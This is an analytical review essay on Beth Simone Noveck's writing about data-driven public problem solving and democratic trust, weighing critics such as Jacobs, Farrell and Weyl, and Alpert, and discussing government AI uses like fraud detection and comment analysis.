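New Orleans had one of the country's highest murder rates when Mayor Mitch Landrieu set up an innovation team in 2012. Noveck writes that the team studied more than fifty years of neighborhood data on murder, other crime, education, unemployment and reoffending. It found that unemployment and violent crime were correlated, and that a small, identifiable group of people committed most of the murders, usually over petty disputes.

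The city's NOLA for Life program then combined jobs and social services with threats of prosecution, and used data to decide which approach suited each person. Murders fell 19 percent in the team's first year and more than 25 percent over two years. In 2018 and 2019 the murder rate was the lowest in almost fifty years, though still among the highest in the country.

These before-and-after figures can't show that the program caused the fall. Murder may have been declining in other cities too. Noveck also measures the two-year drop from a high in 2012, and unusually bad years are often followed by better ones. To separate the program's effect from these other explanations, a study would have to compare New Orleans with similarly violent cities over the same years. Even if murder fell more in New Orleans than in those cities, the comparison wouldn't show whether the jobs or the threats were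 responsible.

The finding about who commits murders is still useful, because if a few people are responsible for most of them, a city can reach many of those people on a limited budget. But mistakes matter much more in New Orleans, where the wrong person could be threatened with prosecution. In the Louisiana case, an official who contacted the wrong person wasted a few minutes of their time.

### Safeguards and the people who don't call

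Noveck acknowledges that machine learning makes errors, and that a model trained on bad or incomplete data will be biased. She gives the example of software that scores video interviews by comparing applicants' answers with those of current employees. If most employees are white and American-born, Black or foreign-born applicants will score poorly.

Noveck also accepts legal scholar Rory Van Loo's point that underfunded agencies may build worse websites than Silicon Valley does. Hiring a company is also risky. The US tax agency contracted with Intuit to offer a free version of Intuit's tax software to people on low incomes, and Intuit allegedly made that version as bad as possible so that people would buy the paid one.

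Noveck wants agencies to train their staff, recruit more people with technical skills, share data securely and have ready-made contracts for buying good tools. In her interview, she adds that agencies should measure effects on minorities, immigrants and the poor separately, because an average can hide those effects. San Francisco's TransBASE program, for example, locates bicycle accidents down to the street corner and looks at who lives there.

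These are sensible measures, but they leave a lot to officials' judgment. The essay doesn't call for agencies to test a model before relying on it, or for a way to challenge a wrong score.

They also do little about the main weakness of complaint data, which is that some neighborhoods report a smaller share of their problems than others. Suppose two neighborhoods each have 100 blocks with rats, but residents report 60 of those blocks in the first and 20 in the second. A model trained to predict complaints will rate the first neighborhood as three times as bad. Twelve years of records won't correct this if the same people keep calling. Breaking the results down by neighborhood won't reveal it either, because the data don't show which blocks have rats that nobody reported. Restaurant inspections suffer less from this problem because inspectors who have visited the restaurants provide the labels.

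There is some evidence that people use 311 unequally. The Chicago Office of Inspector General quotes a city report on tree trimming which found that people in certain areas, mainly majority-white neighborhoods on the North Side, were more likely to file complaints. The report relied on heat maps and other data, and a map of complaints alone can't show whether people in an area are more willing to call or have more trees. But residents also told the auditors that distrust of government, language barriers and unfamiliarity with 311 kept them from calling.

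Analysts in Washington, D.C., had the same difficulty when rodent requests rose by 133 percent in a few years. They couldn't tell whether there were more rats or more callers, according to Data-Smart City Solutions, so they also looked at other data.

Some rats are unlikely to appear in the records. Residents can't see those in the sewers, and people in residential buildings with five or more units had less reason to call Chicago's rodent bureau because it didn't bait there. Those buildings contain about 43 percent of the city's homes.

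Noveck overlooks this, though she worries about unequal participation elsewhere in the same essay. She notes that wealthy, white and educated people dominate civic engagement and that nobody has data on the race of people who comment on federal regulations. Yet she approvingly quotes the scholar Daniel O'Brien's description of 311 callers as the "eyes and ears of the city".

Designed data are a better solution. New York inspected 35,000 properties in eleven neighborhoods in 2007 and 2008 and scored each for signs of rats, which gave it a baseline for judging later work. A city that can't afford this could send crews to a few hundred randomly chosen blocks and compare their findings with the complaints from those blocks. It could then give more weight to complaints from places where people seldom call.

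### Is choosing data political?

Jacobs, a political scientist, objects that data can't lift problem solving above politics. Someone has to decide which data matter and which to discard, and competing interests shape that decision. He considers framing data one of the most powerful ways to favor an interest. He fears that experts absorbed in data could bypass people demanding changes to policies that perpetuate inequality.

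Chicago's rat program is evidence for his view. The department told the Chicago Office of Inspector General that it gave priority to 311 complaints because the public and the city's aldermen expected it to. It reported how quickly it responded, not whether there were fewer rats. It routinely baited certain lakefront and downtown parks because of their "high visibility", while few parks on the South and West Sides got the same service.

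Noveck supplies further evidence for his view. She writes that the Trump administration scrapped a rule in 2019 that had made certain employers submit data on deaths and injuries electronically, and that President Biden reversed course on his first day in office. The dispute is a sign that such data have political consequences.

But Jacobs is less fair when he says that she consistently offers data as the primary source for assessing what the public needs. In her interview, Noveck said that data by themselves don't fully explain a cause, and that stories show why a problem matters and who is affected. Her survey of New Jersey workers also gave them some control over the framing, because they ranked dozens of possible answers written by officials and could add their own.

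Residents' accounts can alert officials to something they have overlooked, but they help less when residents want different things. Someone still has to choose whom to ask and decide what to do when a homeowner wants more poison in the alley and a neighbor wants none.

### Government AI in 2025 and 2026

Noveck wrote in 2021 that the greatest risk new technology posed to democracy was that agencies would "fail to innovate altogether". US federal agencies have since adopted a great deal of AI. Their 2025 inventory listed 3,611 uses, up from 1,757 a year earlier, according to Sidhu and Merluzzi's 2026 article for Georgetown University's Beeck Center, *Governments Are Counting AI Tools. They Should Be Measuring Public Value*.

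Agencies use a significant share of these systems to look for fraud, noncompliance and operational risk. The agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid uses about 250 models and 500 staff to help review 4 to 5 million claims a day, and the tax agency uses machine learning to choose which returns to audit. Meanwhile, eligible Americans forgo more than $140 billion in federal benefits every year, partly because the paperwork is too hard. Sidhu and Merluzzi take this figure from the Government Accountability Office.

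The inventory is a rough guide to priorities, because a minor office tool and a system that reviews millions of claims each count as one use. Sidhu and Merluzzi also describe fraud detection as "watching the public", although doctors, hospitals and suppliers submit most Medicare claims. Several of Noveck's examples involve enforcement too, such as Chile's use of machine learning to predict workplace safety violations. Still, Louisiana's approach would do more about the $140 billion than another fraud model.

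Fraud models can also harm many people even when they are fairly accurate. Suppose 1 percent of 100,000 benefit recipients are committing fraud, and a model catches 90 percent of them while wrongly flagging 5 percent of everyone else. It would flag 900 people who were committing fraud and 4,950 who weren't. If the agency stopped payments before checking, about 85 percent of those who lost their benefits would be innocent. Sidhu and Merluzzi rightly argue that a system has failed if it catches more fraud but wrongly cuts off eligible people.

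Wisconsin used AI to shorten the wait for occupational licenses, which nurses and others need before they can start work. It issued 35 percent more licenses in 2023 and 2024 than in any earlier two-year period, and this added an estimated $54 million in wages. The result is much closer to what Noveck hoped for, though some of the increase may have come from a rise in applicants.

Noveck's 2021 account predates today's language models. She wanted agencies to use machine learning to read public comments. The Federal Communications Commission received 22 million of them in 2017 when it proposed to repeal its net neutrality rule. In her working example, the State Department collected almost a thousand comments on passport services in 2016, and people had to highlight the key points before software could group them. A current language model can summarize comments without that help, which will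 make them easier for agencies to read. It can also write fake ones very cheaply, so agencies will find it harder to know who sent the comments they receive.

State agencies are now adding generative AI, which produces text and other content, to the machine learning they have used for years. *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, reports that AI already makes decisions that can affect food benefits, Medicaid and disability payments for tens of millions of people on low incomes. It advises state leaders to ask whether to use AI before asking how. An official who followed Noveck's method would have to answer that question anyway, because the method starts with the problem, which may not require AI. Louisiana's problem, for example, needed only a list and four questions.

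## Can better problem solving repair democracy? The reviewers' answers

Noveck opens the book with the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. She thinks that solving public problems better could help to save American democracy as well as improve services. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People distrust government because it leaves their problems unsolved.
2. Government could solve many of those problems with the public's help.
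3. So if it solves them, trust will return.

In her talk at the Ralph Bunche Institute, Noveck said people don't trust government because it "doesn't deserve to be trusted". She hopes that a more effective government would win back trust and make people less susceptible to authoritarianism.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow from the premises, because people would also have to notice that government had improved and give it the credit. For example, a family that gets its food benefits sooner may credit the caseworker and still distrust the federal government.

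### Why people distrust government

Noveck herself gives a second cause of distrust, telling Thought Economics that people have spent many years promoting the idea that government is the problem. In the book's introduction, she quotes Ronald Reagan saying this in his inaugural address and explains that she wrote the book because she thinks he was wrong. If politicians taught people to distrust government, better services would have to restore trust despite that message.

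Jacobs blames the conduct of national politicians, including Lyndon Johnson's deception over Vietnam, Watergate, the case for invading Iraq and Donald Trump's lies. Training officials in problem definition would not have prevented any of these. He also blames the financial collapse and the bailouts that followed, which fit Noveck's account better because regulators had failed at their job.

Americans' trust in government is very low, but Noveck sometimes makes it sound lower than it is. In *Why the Future of Democracy May Depend on AI*, she writes, "Only two percent of Americans say they trust their government". That figure almost certainly counts only people who chose the strongest answer in a survey. In the Thought Economics interview, she said that 2 percent trusted government to do right all of the time and 25 percent part of the time.

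### Praise for the method

Most of the praise is for the book's practical advice. Bob Knisely, a retired US federal official, named it his book of the year for 2021. He liked its "bottom up" approach, in which the public helps to define problems instead of applying for help under categories set by a department. He also thought the book held more material than he could cover fully with a graduate class in a year. But he expected this kind of government to cost more and take longer, since officials could no longer judge every application against a checklist. He didn't know whether the approach would make decisions more or less political.

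In *Science*, Ming Ivory credited the book with "a wealth of information" for improving human-centered design in public policy, according to the publisher's praise on NetGalley. John Torpey, who hosted Noveck's talk, said the *Stanford Social Innovation Review* had named it a best book of 2021. He may have meant the year-end collection that the magazine describes as its most popular book excerpts. If so, the honor reflects readers' interest more than critics' judgment.

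Farrell and Weyl call the book possibly the most detailed and serious treatment of how digital tools help democratic government around the world. They largely accept that government can solve more problems with the public's help. They compare Noveck's view with that of the philosopher John Dewey, whom she cites. Dewey held that the wearer of a shoe knows where it pinches, though the shoemaker knows how to make it.

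The publisher's description of Noveck's book accurately quotes a review that calls it "bursting with sage, practical advice". But the same review says that the book "doesn't quite show how to get there", meaning to a better government that has rebuilt its legitimacy.

### Disappointment or fear?

Farrell and Weyl think Noveck misunderstands why citizens fight each other. In their view, people usually fight because they fear what the other side will do with power, and only rarely because government has disappointed them. Faster pothole repairs will not reassure someone who expects the other party to deport her neighbors.

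Farrell and Weyl use the pandemic as an example. Noveck describes what officials built in response to COVID-19, but they say she doesn't address the disputes over how serious the virus was and what government should do about it. She came closer in the Thought Economics interview, where she said people may go without masks because they can't get them, or because of ideology or misinformation. Defining the problem would help officials tell these cases apart. They could then hand out masks where supply was the problem, but she didn't say what they should do where the cause was ideology.

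Noveck argues that people can cooperate without first settling their political differences. In *A community of public servants is at our disposal*, published in The Hill, she wrote that she had seen countless activists and officials solve problems together while "overcoming strong political disagreement". That is encouraging, but people who join such projects are already willing to work with the other side.

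Farrell and Weyl also ask why the method hasn't worked already. Partly thanks to Noveck's efforts, governments spent the previous decade setting up innovation labs and "nudge" units, which use psychology to influence behavior. Farrell and Weyl call it "at best uncertain" that these labs and units had any significant effect on the crisis of trust.

This evidence against Noveck is weaker than it first appears, because the labs were small and a few dozen people in a city office could not be expected to move a national poll. Noveck herself complains that governments train "small pockets" of specialists instead of all public servants. But if only mass training could produce a visible effect, a government would have to spend a great deal before it learned whether she was right, and Farrell and Weyl wonder whether the country can afford the experiment.

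### Taiwan

Noveck and her critics admire Taiwan. She writes that more than 200,000 people have helped to draft 26 national laws through vTaiwan, an online process for consulting the public. It uses Pol.is, software in which people vote on short statements and can add their own but can't reply to one another. The software groups people who vote alike and shows which statements appeal to more than one group. This design gives trolls little opportunity to disrupt the discussion and can reveal agreement that would be hard to see in an ordinary comment section.

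Farrell and Weyl point out that a mass protest came first. On March 18, 2014, students in the Sunflower Movement stormed the national legislature to oppose a trade deal with China and occupied its main chamber for 24 days. Half a million people rallied in support. The government backed down and agreed to concessions that included better oversight of future trade deals.

Audrey Tang helped build the platform on which the protesters talked, agreed on demands and broadcast the occupation. The government then took on Tang and other civic programmers as "reverse mentors" to its ministers. After the protests helped remove the governing party from power, Tang became a minister and could pursue an agenda much like Noveck's nationwide.

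Taiwan therefore illustrates Noveck's methods well but doesn't fit easily with her account of how they spread. She emphasizes the training program Tang created for officials, but according to Farrell and Weyl, officials became interested because protesters had frightened the government and voters had then replaced it.

Taiwan's case alone can't show that such a confrontation is necessary, and it is hard to say how much the platforms achieved. Their results don't bind legislators, and the government has used the platforms for only a small range of issues, though these include gay marriage and the rights of gig workers. Farrell and Weyl say that nearly half of citizens have signed up as active users. That is many times Noveck's figure, so they are presumably counting other government platforms too. They report that some experts think Taiwan's rapid responses to disinformation have reduced polarization,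 but they give no figures for trust before and after.

They suggest that Americans might unite against Chinese state surveillance and the power of Silicon Valley, much as Taiwan's protesters united against closer ties with China. They admit that such a campaign could easily turn into anti-Asian racism and militarism. This plan for restoring trust seems at least as uncertain as training officials.

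### Do better services or participation raise trust?

In her author's note, Noveck mentions that trust rose slightly during the pandemic, when some public institutions were consulting residents and using data in the ways she recommends. She doesn't say what caused the rise, and people often rally behind their government in an emergency, so the rise is weak evidence that better services increase trust.

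Participation might also raise trust. *AI and Democratic Publics* describes the hope that a large, randomly chosen group of citizens can draw on many points of view while avoiding the polarization of ordinary politics. But few people will ever sit in such a group, so even one that works well can raise trust across a country only if everyone else trusts its recommendations.

*Toward a Framework & Evidence for Innovation in Co-Governance (2026)* advises reformers to be skeptical even of their own good ideas, because new forms of engagement can reproduce the inequality and ineffectiveness of the old ones. A state could test Noveck's idea fairly cheaply the next time it improves a service. It could introduce the new version in some counties a year before others, choose the order by lottery, and survey residents of both groups. Residents should be asked separately about their trust in the agency,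 the state and the federal government, since trust might rise in one and not the others.

### Jacobs on politics and power

Jacobs thinks the book revives the old, failed idea that experts can govern better by rising above politics. He quotes Noveck's wish to "elevate evidence over politics" and her description of a model of governing as "not political". He compares her with the economist Alan Blinder, who proposed handing tax policy to an independent body like the Federal Reserve.

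The comparison is unfair in one important way, because Blinder wanted to move decisions from elected politicians to specialists, whereas Noveck wants officials to share them with residents. In her talk, she argued that managing diabetes every day makes someone a kind of expert in it, and criticized the idea that the best-educated official knows best.

Jacobs has a better case against Noveck's language. Noveck told Thought Economics that civil servants should move away from a "relentless focus on policy and ideology" and toward project management and problem solving. But policy and ideology often determine which problems officials may solve. Louisiana's leaders chose to expand Medicaid, for example, while other states' leaders refused on ideological grounds.

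He also accuses her of repeating the discredited claim that both parties are at fault. This accusation is hard to reconcile with her author's note, which blames the Capitol attack on a campaign of falsehoods led by Trump and stoked by members of the Republican Party. She also does not deny that public problems are political, and in her talk she placed them in a "highly politicized environment".

Jacobs's most serious complaint is about inequality. White households in the United States have more than 11 times the net worth of Black families, and he says the gap has lasted for nearly six decades. Jacobs thinks Noveck's phrase "unnecessary income inequality" makes inequality sound like an oversight rather than the result of policy. He thinks her examples, such as planting trees and reducing sugary foods, are worthwhile but far too small. They don't address the racial gap in access to mortgages,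 for instance.

Noveck and Jacobs also mean different things by power. Noveck follows Bertrand Russell in defining it as the ability to produce the effects one wants. On this view, someone who learns to carry out a project gains power. Jacobs uses the political theorist Steven Lukes's account, which includes the power to keep an issue from coming up and the power to make people accept their circumstances. A resident could master all seven of Noveck's skills, and the city could still refuse to discuss rents.

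During Noveck's talk, Torpey brought up the power to keep problems off the agenda. She replied that ordinary people can now set agendas and spend real money. Her main example was participatory budgeting, in which residents decide how to use part of a public budget. She said that thousands of communities do this, with hundreds of millions of dollars in total. That averages less than half a million dollars per community, so participatory budgeting probably doesn't change who makes most of the large decisions.

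The book's introduction does mention bigger changes. Officials in Mexico City drew on the public's ideas for a new constitution, and Virginia's authorities removed Confederate monuments. But the removal of the monuments is a better example of Jacobs's kind of politics than of Noveck's. Virginia's cities gained the power to remove them in 2020, after years of protest and an election that changed the majority in the state legislature.

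Jacobs wants organized groups of marginalized people to work with decision-makers to change the structures behind inequality. He cites the civil rights movement and the long fight over the Affordable Care Act, which extended medical care to tens of millions of people. Political struggle won that law, but the government still had to make it work, and the federal website for buying insurance under it barely functioned when it opened in 2013. The skills Noveck teaches are useful for putting a law into practice, but much less useful to people still trying to pass one against powerful opponents.

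### The argument in "Reboot"

Noveck's next book, *Reboot: AI and the Race to Save Democracy* (Yale University Press, June 2026), keeps much of the earlier argument. She calls democracy a "solvable problem" and asks why the United States has no equivalent of the National Institutes of Health for democratic trust. She still wants governments to use data to improve services and to design solutions with the people affected. In California, for example, parents of children with disabilities are helping to build an AI tool that explains the long documents listing the support their children should get.

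AI also offers a way around a problem she faced in 2008, when Barack Obama's transition team asked the public for policy ideas. The team received 44,000 and had no way to make sense of them. Bowling Green, Kentucky, recently asked residents what they wanted for the city's future. Nearly 8,000 people took part, offering almost 4,000 ideas and more than a million responses to them. AI tools helped the organizers find where people agreed, and the results are shaping the city's 25-year plan. This happened without anyone first occupying a legislature, though a city plan is a much easier subject than immigration.

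Los Angeles uses AI to predict who is likely to become homeless, so that caseworkers can call them before they lose their homes. Noveck reports that 86 percent of people in the program keep their housing. Judging the program's effect requires knowing how many similar people keep their housing without a call, since even those at high risk often avoid eviction.

*Kirkus Reviews*' "Reboot" calls the book "smart, incisive" and notes that Noveck acknowledges AI's problems with privacy, surveillance and bias. The reviewer also thinks the subject is too large for one volume to treat deeply.

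Cory Alpert (2026), in *Can AI save democracy?*, makes a complaint similar to Farrell and Weyl's. He says Noveck assumes that democracy lacks enough institutional capacity and well-processed information, when its real problem is "a crisis of trust". He compares her with American liberals who hoped that fact-checking would defeat Trump. In his view, legitimacy comes from citizens feeling that government made decisions with them, so even if an algorithm chooses an excellent bus route, "nobody asked for" it.

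Noveck agrees with more of this than Alpert allows. Her account of Bowling Green is about residents making proposals, and she says that participation feels hollow because institutions haven't built real ways for people to contribute. But if Alpert is right that people trust only the decisions they helped to make, Bowling Green's exercise can't have done much for residents who stayed out of it. Most of them will judge the plan by what the city builds, as Noveck would expect.

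But Alpert also describes a passage near the end of *Reboot* in which Noveck imagines AI avatars of voters and representatives debating the country's direction while the humans get on with their lives. People could still step in, but he finds the idea dystopian. It is also hard to reconcile with Noveck's own case for participation, because a resident whose avatar debated the city plan would learn nothing about her neighbors and have little more reason to trust the result.
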